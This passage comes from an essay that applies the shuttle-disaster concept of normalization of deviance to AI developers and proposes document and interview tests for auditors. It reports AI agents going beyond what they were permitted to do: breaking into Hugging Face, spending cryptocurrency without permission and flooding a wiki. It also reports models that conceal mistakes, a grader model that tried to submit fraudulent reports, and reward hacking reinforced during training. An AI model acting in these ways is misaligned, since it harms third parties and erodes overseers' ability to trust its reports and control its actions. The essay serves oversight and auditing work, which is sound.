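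The June 27 decision is the closest thing in the published record to a formal acceptance of an anomaly. Responders had correctly traced a real alert to its source, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. A likely reason is that a test of hacking ability is expected to set off security alarms, so the alert may have seemed explained once staff knew where it came from. NASA called foam strikes "in-family" for a similar reason, but knowing where an anomaly came from doesn't show that it is harmless.

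In early July the responders went further. They removed the credentials the agents had been sharing, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and told the software's maker about one of them. Within a day of testing resuming, the agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the message board, which OpenAI had cleared only as a side effect of its repairs. Like the leak check after flight 51-B, the repairs were sensible but did not fix the underlying cause.

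OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which implies that staff had a standard and did not meet it. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but neither statement makes clear whether continuing the test on June 27 complied with it.

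OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on much of its other work but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably a little optimistic, because the company had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The published account does not explain whether somebody had decided to leave these tests unmonitored or nobody had thought about it.

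The evidence points more to poor escalation than to a gradually rising limit. The sequence took about eight weeks and contains no series of decisions in which each was justified by citing the last, but a few more decisions like the one on June 27 would make such a series. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account of the earliest signs, because the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, concentrated on July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents in training were out of scope (Redwood Research, 2026).

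OpenAI made substantial changes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused the main training runs for the models it was preparing to release and delayed the release of the next one, Astra. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue.

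Responders had already established that the alert was real, but the new rule would have stopped the test on June 27 only if someone had also classed the alert as one of the most severe. If OpenAI's standards slip in future, severity classification is a likely place for it to happen, since staff could follow the 30-minute rule perfectly while putting fewer alerts in the category it covers.

### Nineteen cases, most of them months late

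The Hugging Face break-in was one of many incidents. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define when it should share such incidents.

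OpenAI published a disclosure policy and six incidents about ten days later. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The policy is voluntary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally.

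By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one of those three, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency without permission on June 26, and OpenAI found out in September. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that by September 26 the company had warned more than 100 organizations about agent activity that might have affected them.

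A long delay before publication would be evidence of normalized deviance only if the company already knew of the problem. If a company finds a problem in September and publishes it in October, it was slow to detect the problem but reasonably open about it. If it knew in June, someone had four months to decide that the matter was not worth reporting. The three June cases were failures of detection. The wiki case is less clear, because the public accounts do not establish when OpenAI staff first knew of it or what they thought it meant.

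Publishing these cases may well be a sign of learning. Before Challenger, by contrast, NASA's managers dropped O-ring damage from their reports while it continued. OpenAI searched its old records with better tools, found cases nobody outside had noticed, and published them with labels as unflattering as "critical". It also extended its monitoring to all its tests and to all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

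However, OpenAI did this after a break-in it could not have kept quiet and after outsiders had found the wiki. NASA also became much more open after each of its accidents. What OpenAI published from August onwards is good evidence of its attitude since then, but weaker evidence of how staff treated strange results in the spring.

Outsiders also cannot use the number of reports to compare companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply have been writing more down. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

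### Recklessness, poor security or drift?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before it, and that its culture puts growth ahead of safety (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

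Bonta describes misconduct, but the public evidence also fits normalization of deviance. An on-call engineer would have given the same advice on June 27 whether they thought "this is risky, but we have a deadline" or "this is just what the hacking test does." Vaughan could choose between the two explanations only after reading NASA's internal papers.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published papers like those. Bonta's office complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The lawsuit may eventually produce the internal records. They could show how the team that saw the message board in late May recorded it and whom they told. They could also show who approved the restart on July 7, whether that person knew about the June alert, and whether earlier tests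 had set off similar alerts that staff closed in the same way.

The total number of incidents is also unclear. Bonta alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier. The two figures may reflect different definitions, but an auditor would want to see how the company decided which cases to publish.

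Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offer a third explanation, that these incidents are primarily security failures. They argue that OpenAI did not adequately control its agents, although known methods would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's estimate of what its own monitoring could have caught supports this view. They say the field needs more research on controlling agents, and also organizational changes so that companies use the methods that already exist. They want standards for how companies govern themselves to be a main way of pacing AI development.

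If they are right, "drift" may be the wrong word, because it implies that a company once met a standard and then moved away from it, not that it never took basic precautions. Drift would leave an auditor a series of approvals that slowly became more lenient, while neglect would leave hardly any approvals. From what is publicly known, the unmonitored tests look more like neglect.

Kapoor and Narayanan also see some reason for optimism. The agents' misbehaviour became obvious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This gives companies a chance to correct themselves early. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise during testing.

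The shuttle's history suggests that this optimism is a little too strong. O-ring damage was also visible and well documented for more than four years without causing harm, and this was a large part of why people stopped worrying about it. But NASA's engineers were not being sued over the damage, and small failures probably do more good when outsiders know about them. This is a strong argument for companies to disclose them, even late.

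### When the written standard moves

OpenAI's changes look like learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since they came after safety incidents and made the rules stricter. In May 2025 the company made behaviour problems a reason to block a launch. In August 2026 it required monitoring of all training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. But NASA also made its leak check stricter after 51-B, and then relied on the stricter check to declare the problem closed. Whether a new safeguard shows learning therefore depends partly on what the company uses it to justify.

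A standard can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. After the break-in, people disagreed about whether the models involved had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework for hacking. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought that, on a plain reading, they had. Fortune also noted that the wording is open to dispute, because the threshold requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this. In August it wrote that its Astra models "may" have critical hacking capabilities.

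The outcome of this dispute determines whether OpenAI was complying with its own policy in July. If the company reads "all severity levels" strictly, a model can do alarming things without crossing the line, and if the company repeats that reading for a more capable model, the line has in effect moved. An outsider comparing two editions of the policy would see no change, so an auditor would need to find the internal decision on each model and compare the reasoning.

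When a company rewrites the policy itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026, outsiders can at least compare the two texts and read the stated reasons. If the company cites test results, they can ask to see the tests. A company may instead argue that holding back alone is pointless while its competitors continue. That argument may be sincere, and even correct, but it isn't evidence that the old safeguard was unnecessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for updating it and approving the changes. If staff follow the procedure, the company should have a record of who argued for each change and why.

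### Where a model is unlike a booster

Much of what a model does has no written standard as clear as the one for the O-rings. OpenAI's Model Spec covers some behaviour, including sycophancy, for which the company had a rule but no test. For other behaviour it has neither. OpenAI has begun using AI judges to look for misbehaviour in real conversations, partly because, it says, this can reveal areas where the Model Spec is less prescriptive. In those areas a developer will sometimes have to decide what is acceptable after seeing what the model does. This was a warning sign at NASA, but it is often unavoidable for an AI developer, so an auditor would have to check whether the company then wrote the new standard down and held the next model to it.

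NASA also had far fewer cases to review. Twelve flights had O-ring erosion in more than four years, few enough to discuss each one at a readiness review. OpenAI's judges work across millions of conversations and find some problems that users never notice. Staff can't meet about each problem, so they have to sort them by rule or leave the sorting to other AI models. A company could come to accept more problems by changing one line in a sorting rule, without a meeting.

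Developers can also run the same test a million times, whereas NASA could never have flown enough shuttles to show that a failure was rare. If nothing goes wrong in a million runs, the calculation that gave NASA an upper bound of 12 percent after 24 flights gives one of about 3 in a million. However, that bound holds only under the conditions of the test. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the hacking test and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A low rate measured in one setup could therefore understate the rate in another by a factor of a hundred.

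The product also keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Each update makes past success weaker evidence, because the current model is slightly different from the one that behaved well last month. But the company can undo a mistake quickly. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day, whereas NASA needed 32 months to fix its boosters. A company can reasonably accept more risk in a product it can withdraw overnight, as long as withdrawing it also undoes the harm. OpenAI could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face by withdrawing a model.

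Accepting a bad result in AI training can also make the next one more likely, which was not true of NASA's O-rings. A scoring program rewards a model for completing its tasks. If the program doesn't detect that the model cheated, it gives the reward anyway, and the model learns to cheat more. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that this contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI found evidence for it. Certain kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model involved, and the training had reinforced them. This could happen without anyone deciding that cheating was acceptable, because the scoring program had in effect accepted it thousands of times before any person reviewed the results.

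Finally, Marshall's inspectors could count on finding any soot or damage once they took the joint apart, but AI models can try to hide evidence of what they have done. One of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September involved a model that left notes for its future self about concealing mistakes, with advice such as "Be transparent only if asked". In another, on October 6, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found. METR argued that month that, as AI systems start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. A falling count of anomalies at an AI developer could mean better repairs or less reporting, as at NASA, but it could also mean that the models have become better at avoiding detection.

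## Which documents would show an AI developer accepting failed checks?

A falling count of anomalies is ambiguous, so an auditor has to read the files behind it. At NASA, much of the evidence of drift was in pairs of documents that nobody compared, such as the shuttle's specification and the slides from a launch review some twenty years later. Eight such comparisons would have turned up evidence of drift before either the Challenger or the Columbia accident, and an auditor could make all eight at an AI developer.

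### Limits and labels

The most basic test is to compare every result with the limit the organization first wrote down, whatever the previous result was. The shuttle's specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the fuel tank, except material that heating would normally wear away. Of the 79 flights with pictures, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on 65. After a change in the foam made the shedding worse in 1997, engineers worked on it over nine flights, and NASA closed the problem once it judged that the shedding was down to an "acceptable level", which was the level before the change.

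The auditor would take the first written limit for a test and list every later release's result against it. A result over that limit, with no signed decision to change it, would show the developer accepting a failed check. A release file that compares the result only with the previous model's is weaker evidence, but the auditor should follow it up. If the company never set a limit, the auditor can use the first figure that staff accepted in writing.

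The second test is to check for changes in wording. In June 1992 a piece of foam 26 inches long broke off near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, and the heat shield came back with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices closed reports on the foam loss, one labeling it an "accepted flight risk" and the other "not considered a flight or safety issue". NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that nobody could completely eliminate, while the other label meant there was no threat to the crew or vehicle, so at least one office was wrong.

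An auditor can list the terms that successive release documents use for the result of the same check, with the date and figure for each. A "failure" might become a "known limitation" and later "expected behaviour". A softer label counts as a finding if the figure stayed the same or got worse and nobody did any new analysis before the label changed.

Outsiders would find such changes hard to see, even in published documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Someone who read only the companies' own accounts of the revisions would have missed 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings out of their accounts, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. In nine cases,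 a company replaced a file with an altered version without changing the version number.

The percentages are rough because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the scheme and held the hypothesis, reviewed about a third of the rows. No second person coded them independently. A company may also have good reasons to weaken a commitment. But structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how specialization hides problems, would explain why accounts are patchy but not why they leave out weakenings more often than other changes. Zhu suggests that this slant fits better with organizations that display one set of rules and follow another.

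An auditor can apply the same method to internal rules that outsiders never see. For each rule, the auditor checks whether the new version changes what the rule covers, its threshold, who must act, what the company has to disclose or what happens after a failure. The auditor also checks whether the wording has changed in strength, for example from "must" to "may".

A third test is whether limits or test methods changed after a result. The dates on NASA's charts show that it set its 0.090-inch maximum for O-ring erosion after the damage. At an AI developer, the equivalent records are the version history of thresholds, prompts and grading rules, and a log of every run, including those that staff discarded. An edit counts as a finding if it was made between the first result and the approval and turned a fail into a pass.

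Some of these edits will be correct, because grading software has bugs. The auditor can ask whether staff also checked passing results for bugs. If they examine only failures, their corrections will nearly always improve the score. Repeating a test also makes a pass more likely. A model with a 1 in 4 chance of passing each attempt by luck has a 68 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

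### Closures and deadlines

The fourth test is whether staff closed anomalies without knowing the cause. When the tank first lost foam from the same spot in 1983, NASA closed the problem because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The closure papers described those repairs, and the review papers for the next launch did not mention any fix for the shedding. In 1992 Atlantis came back with two gouges in the leading edge of its wing, the part that foam later broke on Columbia. NASA closed that report as "unexplained" but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch.

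An auditor can sort an AI developer's closed incidents by whether staff demonstrated the cause by experiment, guessed it, or only repaired the effects. A missing cause proves little by itself, but it becomes an audit finding when the same behaviour returns and staff close the new case by citing the earlier closure.

The fifth test is whether any actions were still open at release. In October 2002 foam from the same area hit one of the boosters that carried Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have forced a resolution before the next launch. Managers instead assigned the tank's project office an "action" due December 5, although the next shuttle was scheduled to fly on November 10. They later moved the due date until after Columbia's flight. Because this was only an action, program rules did not require discussing it at Columbia's readiness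 review, and the review's documents do not mention it.

The developer's equivalent is its issue tracker, exported with the history of every field. A due date set or moved past the release is a finding. The auditor should also look for severity labels lowered shortly before approval, since severity often decides whether an issue can block a release.

The sixth test is whether anyone updated the risk assessments after an anomaly. NASA's assessment of debris, Hazard Report 37, listed foam loss as an accepted risk, and engineers did not revise it after the October 2002 strike. NASA had processes for analyzing hazards when engineers designed or changed a part, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had none for when a part did not perform as expected.

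AI developers now have comparable documents. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. Suppose a developer assumes in such a report that agents in a test cannot contact one another, and its incident log later shows that they did. If the assumption is still in the report three months later without a note about the incident, the auditor can report that as a finding.

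Old versions of a developer's documents help show what has changed. When METR (2026) revised its review of a risk report from Anthropic, it published both the original and the update, each with an appendix listing the differences. Anthropic has published a list of changes for four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, as Zhu found. Outsiders cannot check the list without those texts, so an auditor should ask for them.

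### What reached the people who decided

The seventh test is to trace a problem from the engineers' report to the executives' summary. In February 1985, the briefing on flight 51-C's O-rings shrank from 26 charts to 16, and then to two at headquarters, which left out the engineers' warning about cold.

A short summary doesn't prove that anything important was left out, so the auditor should list the warnings and caveats in the engineers' version and mark the last document in which each one appears. For an AI release, the documents might be the evaluation report, the safety team's recommendation, the slides, the minutes and the published system card. The auditor should report any caveat that could have changed the decision but was missing from what the decision-makers saw. This check is easier if the company follows Barkett and colleagues' recommendation that staff write down safety objections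 and managers answer them in writing.

The last test is to recalculate failure rates, because the original figures may come from a selected sample. At the launch review that followed the October 2002 strike, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam ramps where the struts met the tank would stay on. It counted only the 61 flights since the last known loss, which left out three earlier losses. It also counted the ramp on the right side of the tank, which had never been seen to shed foam. One loss in 122 ramps is a loss rate of 0.8 percent, which is probably how the office got its figure.

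NASA had usable pictures of the left ramp from 71 flights. Counting only those flights, the four known foam losses would have given a rate of nearly 6 percent. A review requested by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found two more losses on NASA's film that nobody had noticed, which would have raised the rate to more than 8 percent. In effect, the safety office had treated flights without pictures as flights without foam loss.

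An AI developer could understate its failure rate by counting test runs that nobody monitored, leaving out runs that crashed, or starting the count after the latest fix. The auditor should recalculate the rate from all the runs except those in which nobody could have seen a failure. A rate much higher than the developer's is a finding unless staff wrote down their reason for excluding runs before they saw the results.

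### The records to request

Together the eight tests need a fairly short list of records:

- anomaly and incident logs, with their edit history and any reports that staff decided were not incidents
- waivers and exceptions, with reasons and expiry dates, and any document that does the same job under another name
- all evaluation runs and reruns, with the versions of the model, prompts and grading software
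- every version of the thresholds and test methods, with the date and the approver
- release-review slides, checklists and minutes, including drafts and written dissent
- risk assessments, with all their revisions
- records of computing use and deployments, to check that the other records are complete

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, calls for many of the same documents, including release checklists, escalation logs, decision records and meeting notes. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest reading unredacted board and risk committee minutes to find releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They also suggest looking for cases where the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If a company has made dozens of releases with no such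 case, its models may be excellent or its framework may have no effect on its decisions.

The auditor should first ask the company to suspend deletion of records. In a made-up audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's ordinary retention rules had erased the data on an incident before anyone investigated it. Records written by AI agents need extra care because models sometimes conceal what they have done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tamper-evident logs of agents' tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans they rejected, so that authorized people can reconstruct what happened.

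Developers will refuse some requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason not to, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, recommending that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors may. In any case, the auditor should publish a list of what the company withheld, because readers can easily mistake a clean result on some of the records for a clean result on all of them.

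### Tracing and sampling

Auditors can follow the records in two directions, and each finds things that the other misses.

An auditor tracing forward picks an anomaly, such as an alert, and follows it through the incident log, the severity rating, the search for a cause, the risk assessment and the slides for the next release. The records may stop early, as they did for the O-ring erosion on flight 51-D, which never reached a readiness review. An auditor working back from the next launch approval would have missed the erosion because nothing in the approval referred to it.

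Tracing backward starts from a release and checks the evidence for each claim in its approval. Two of the reasons on the slides that justified flying after the October 2002 foam strike were that the foam ramp had not changed since an earlier flight and that the design and process had not changed over the last 60 tanks. The ramp's design records would have shown that both were wrong. A third reason, that the workers who applied the foam all had more than 20 years' experience, was true but did not make the foam less likely to come off.

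The developer must not choose which cases the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model. The auditor needs a complete list of releases and incidents, built from several sources. Computing records can reveal a model missing from the release list. The alerting system may hold alerts with no matching incident, and gaps in ticket numbers may indicate deletions. The auditor should draw a random sample only after the developer has handed over the full list, so that nobody can clean up the chosen files in advance.

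A random sample of 60 closed incidents is enough to catch a common fault, since it has more than a 95 percent chance of including at least one example if 1 in 20 closures has the fault. The auditor should examine every incident in the most severe category and draw the random sample from the rest, including reports that staff dismissed, because a company that is becoming more tolerant will rate more of its problems as less severe or dismiss them.

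However, drift appears only across a series of incidents, so 60 unrelated files may each look reasonable. An auditor who read only the file for flight 61-A would have seen O-ring damage within past experience and a sensible note to that effect. For each incident in the sample, the auditor should therefore pull the files on every earlier incident of the same kind and read them in order.

### An invented example

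Suppose a developer tests whether its AI agent stops when told to, and sets a limit of 1 failure per 100 runs. It also passes a release if its failure rate is no more than 0.6 failures per 100 runs above the previous release's. The figures here are made up.

| Release | Failures per 100 runs | Highest rate that would pass | Over the original limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Yes |
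| 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Yes |

Every release passed, but four of the five exceeded the original limit, and the fifth failed 3.5 times as often as the first. By the tenth release, the failure rate could reach 5.8 per 100 without any release breaking the rule.

Somebody may have added the allowance in good faith, so that bad luck would not block a sound release. If the developer runs the test 1,000 times per release, two models that both truly fail 2 percent of the time will differ by 0.6 points or more about a third of the time. The mistake was to measure the allowance from the previous release. None of the four rises is large enough to distinguish from chance, but the total rise, from 0.8 to 2.8 percent, is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the developer had added the 0.6 points to the original limit,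 the ceiling would have stayed at 1.6 percent and the third release would have failed.

The auditor would next check when the company wrote the rule. If the rule predates the first release and includes a note about chance variation, that suggests a design error. If staff wrote it in the week after the second release scored 1.3, they probably meant to let that release through. The auditor should also check whether the allowance was always 0.6. The first three rises were 0.5 or less, and the fifth release needed the whole 0.6, so an earlier version of the rule may have allowed only 0.5.

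The auditor should then check whether the slides for the fifth release mention the limit of 1. If they only compare 2.8 with 2.2, the people who approved the release may not have known about the limit. The auditor should ask them what figure would have made them refuse, and look for a document written before the test that gives the same figure.

Finally, the auditor should have the developer run the first model on the current test. If that model now fails about 2.8 times per 100, the test has become harder and the models have not got worse. This would largely clear the developer, although it should still restate its limit for the new test.

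Two other explanations could clear the company. It may have added a separate safeguard that stops nine out of ten of these failures before they have any effect, so that only 0.28 per 100 get through. It would need to show that it tested the safeguard before relying on it, and that the failures that get through are not the most serious ones. Or the company may have formally raised the limit before the results came in, because of new evidence about how much harm a failure does.

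Chance can explain the result of only the second release, or at most the third. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would fail 13 or more times in 1,000 runs about one time in five, but it would fail 22 or more times less than once in 1,000 such tests. The developer could also point out that no user had complained, or that competitors' models did worse, but neither is evidence that 2.8 is safe.

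### What documents cannot settle

Some decisions are made in conversations that nobody records. The telefax that Thiokol sent before Challenger's launch gives its managers' reasons but not the private discussion in which they reversed their advice. At an AI developer, the equivalent discussion might happen on a call or in a chat that deletes itself. The auditor can detect the gap, for instance when a file contains a serious objection on Tuesday and an approval on Wednesday with nothing in between, but cannot learn from the file what was said.

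Other records will be missing or legally protected. Companies often ask lawyers to lead incident investigations, and in the United States confidential communications made to get legal advice are generally privileged, so the company may withhold them. The underlying facts are not privileged, so an auditor can still ask for the run logs, alerts and timestamps. Companies facing lawsuits also have a reason to write less down. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear what evaluators will uncover, and suggest agreeing beforehand on how to publish findings, redact sensitive information and respond if a court demands the records.

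False alarms will be common. If each of the eight tests wrongly flagged a sound release 10 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, 57 percent of sound releases would fail at least one. An AI team with good monitoring may also seem to have the worst models because it detects more of its problems. Similarly, five of the seven known losses of foam from the tank's left ramp happened on Columbia's flights, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noticed that NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30. A single failed test should therefore lead to more questions, but an anomaly that fails four or five, as the October 2002 foam strike did, is much harder to explain away.

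An organization can also have its paperwork in order and still run unsafe systems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor should therefore rerun some of the developer's evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit thorough enough to include this might cost $1 million or more. Such an audit would still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditor had not sampled.

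Staff will also learn what auditors look for. They may write "cause confirmed" where they used to write "probably", or set a generous limit before the test so that nobody has to change it afterwards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, but also describes how form-filling can go wrong. It cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance while people avoided "uncomfortable knowledge".

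An auditor's best protection is probably records that people don't write by hand. Staff can easily improve the wording of a closure note, but faking thousands of timestamped test runs is harder. If the explanations become more confident from one year to the next while the same failures recur at the same rate in the run logs, the staff have probably changed their wording without learning more about the failures.

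## What can interviews show that documents do not?

In December 1982 NASA changed the booster joint's rating to show that it had no dependable backup seal. After the accident, investigators learned from interviews that several of the people who managed the joint had still thought the second O-ring would work.

### The backup that managers still counted on

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification for flying with only one O-ring sealing the joint. In 1986, an investigator asked him what it would have taken to restore the old 1R rating, which treated the joint as having a backup seal. "I thought it was already 1R," he replied, and then agreed that he had only been hoping for it.

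Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program in Houston when it approved the waiver, told the Rogers Commission he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time". William Rogers thought this sounded almost contradictory and asked whether experience had shown that the backup worked. Lunney said he knew of no such experience. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought the joint would lose its backup only if the metal parts fit unusually loosely and the first ring failed more than about 0.17 seconds after ignition, when pressure had bent the joint open. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, and George Hardy, who had managed it before him, largely agreed.

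The managers had some grounds for this view. NASA's entry for the joint described it as fully redundant at the first moment of pressure, and noted that the second ring might lose contact "in some cases". But the new rating meant that nobody should count on the second ring, and Mulloy was still counting on it in his February 1985 charts. The managers had also considered only the dimensions of the metal parts, not how slowly cold rubber springs back.

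After a fatal accident, witnesses have a reason to say they had believed there was a backup, but the 1985 charts support this testimony. In 1984 an auditor could have found the discrepancy by asking each of them what would happen if the first O-ring failed and comparing the answers with the joint's rating.

### Estimates a thousand times apart

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle; the program lost two in its first 113 flights.

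In a lecture at Caltech, Feynman (1987) said he had asked Marshall for a couple of engineers to discuss the main engines, without managers present. The next morning he found managers there too, with a 123-page book of slides that staff had put together overnight. After two hours they had covered 20 pages. Feynman asked whether engineers and managers understood the engines differently, as they had with the boosters, and Lovingood said "No, of course not." Feynman then had everyone write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him he said 1 in 100,000.

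The direct question got a confident wrong answer. Written answers worked better, probably because nobody could adjust a figure after hearing the others. Feynman tested only four people, and Lovingood may have been repeating an official number. Senior NASA officials had given the same number to Louis Ullian, a range safety officer deciding whether the shuttle should carry explosives so controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Even if he was, an auditor would want to know that managers were repeating a figure their own engineers thought was hundreds of times too low.

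Engineers disagreed among themselves as well. According to Feynman's appendix, Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. An auditor should therefore compare answers across teams and employers as well as ranks. Feynman also found good practice among the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's flight software, who communicated well and were careful not to loosen their criteria for accepting a flight.

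At the Kennedy center, the supervisor of booster assembly told Feynman that he had admonished workers for using too much pressure to squeeze a used booster back into shape. The foreman had never heard of this and said, correctly, that his workers had followed the manual. The manual's procedure was to tighten a nut once the pressure reached its limit of 1,250 pounds, which raised the pressure to 1,350. The workers had noticed many other problems, but they had to report them in writing, and many of them did not know how to write a good memo. An auditor who read only the files would have missed problems that the workers knew about.

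### Protecting witnesses and checking what they say

People who have made mistakes, or who know that others have, often fear dismissal or prosecution if they speak. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore promised its witnesses confidentiality, as it explained in an appendix, *The Investigation* (2003). Witnesses did not speak under oath. They signed transcripts of their interviews, and only the Board's 13 members and a few staff could read those transcripts. The public could not obtain the statements through freedom-of-information requests, and Congress had only limited access under a written agreement. The Board left NASA and Congress to judge personal responsibility, but promised to notify them if it found evidence of crime or wilful negligence.

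Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, thought confidential interviews would let it learn things the Rogers Commission never could have, according to Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003). But confidentiality also meant the public would never see the testimony of the managers who had decided what to do about the foam strike during Columbia's flight. Gehman's safeguard was to corroborate anything a witness said in confidence before it went into the report, since the witness might just be angry with the boss.

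The Rogers Commission relied mostly on public hearings and had three months to finish. Its staff looked for witnesses who could explain the flawed decisions, which biased the sample. Fifteen working engineers joined the teleconference the night before the launch, but only the seven who opposed launching testified in public.

Vaughan had time to correct for this. She worked from about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 staff interviews and went through the booster decisions in chronological order. For each decision, she identified who had taken part and compared what they said later with documents showing what they had done at the time. She put off interviewing the five main NASA managers until 1992, six years after she began, because she expected them to repeat their testimony unless she knew enough to ask different questions. Each of these interviews lasted four to eight hours. She then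 sent a draft of the book to the people she had interviewed. They corrected mostly minor facts, and only Roger Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, saying "You make us sound like puppets."

An audit cannot take ten years, but auditors can follow the same order. They should read the files first and then ask people about particular decisions.

### Questions for an AI developer

An auditor could put the same questions separately to the people who run the tests, their managers and the executives who approve releases, preferably on the same day. Each person should write down any figures before discussing them.

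| Question | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|
| What result would have stopped the last release? | The limit that staff wrote down before the test |
| When did a safety result last delay a release, and for how long? | Planned and actual release dates |
| Which alarm used to worry people but is now routine? | The first reports of that alarm |
| If this safeguard failed, what would catch the problem? | Tests of the second safeguard by itself |
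| How often will this failure happen in the next 1,000 uses? | The measured rate |

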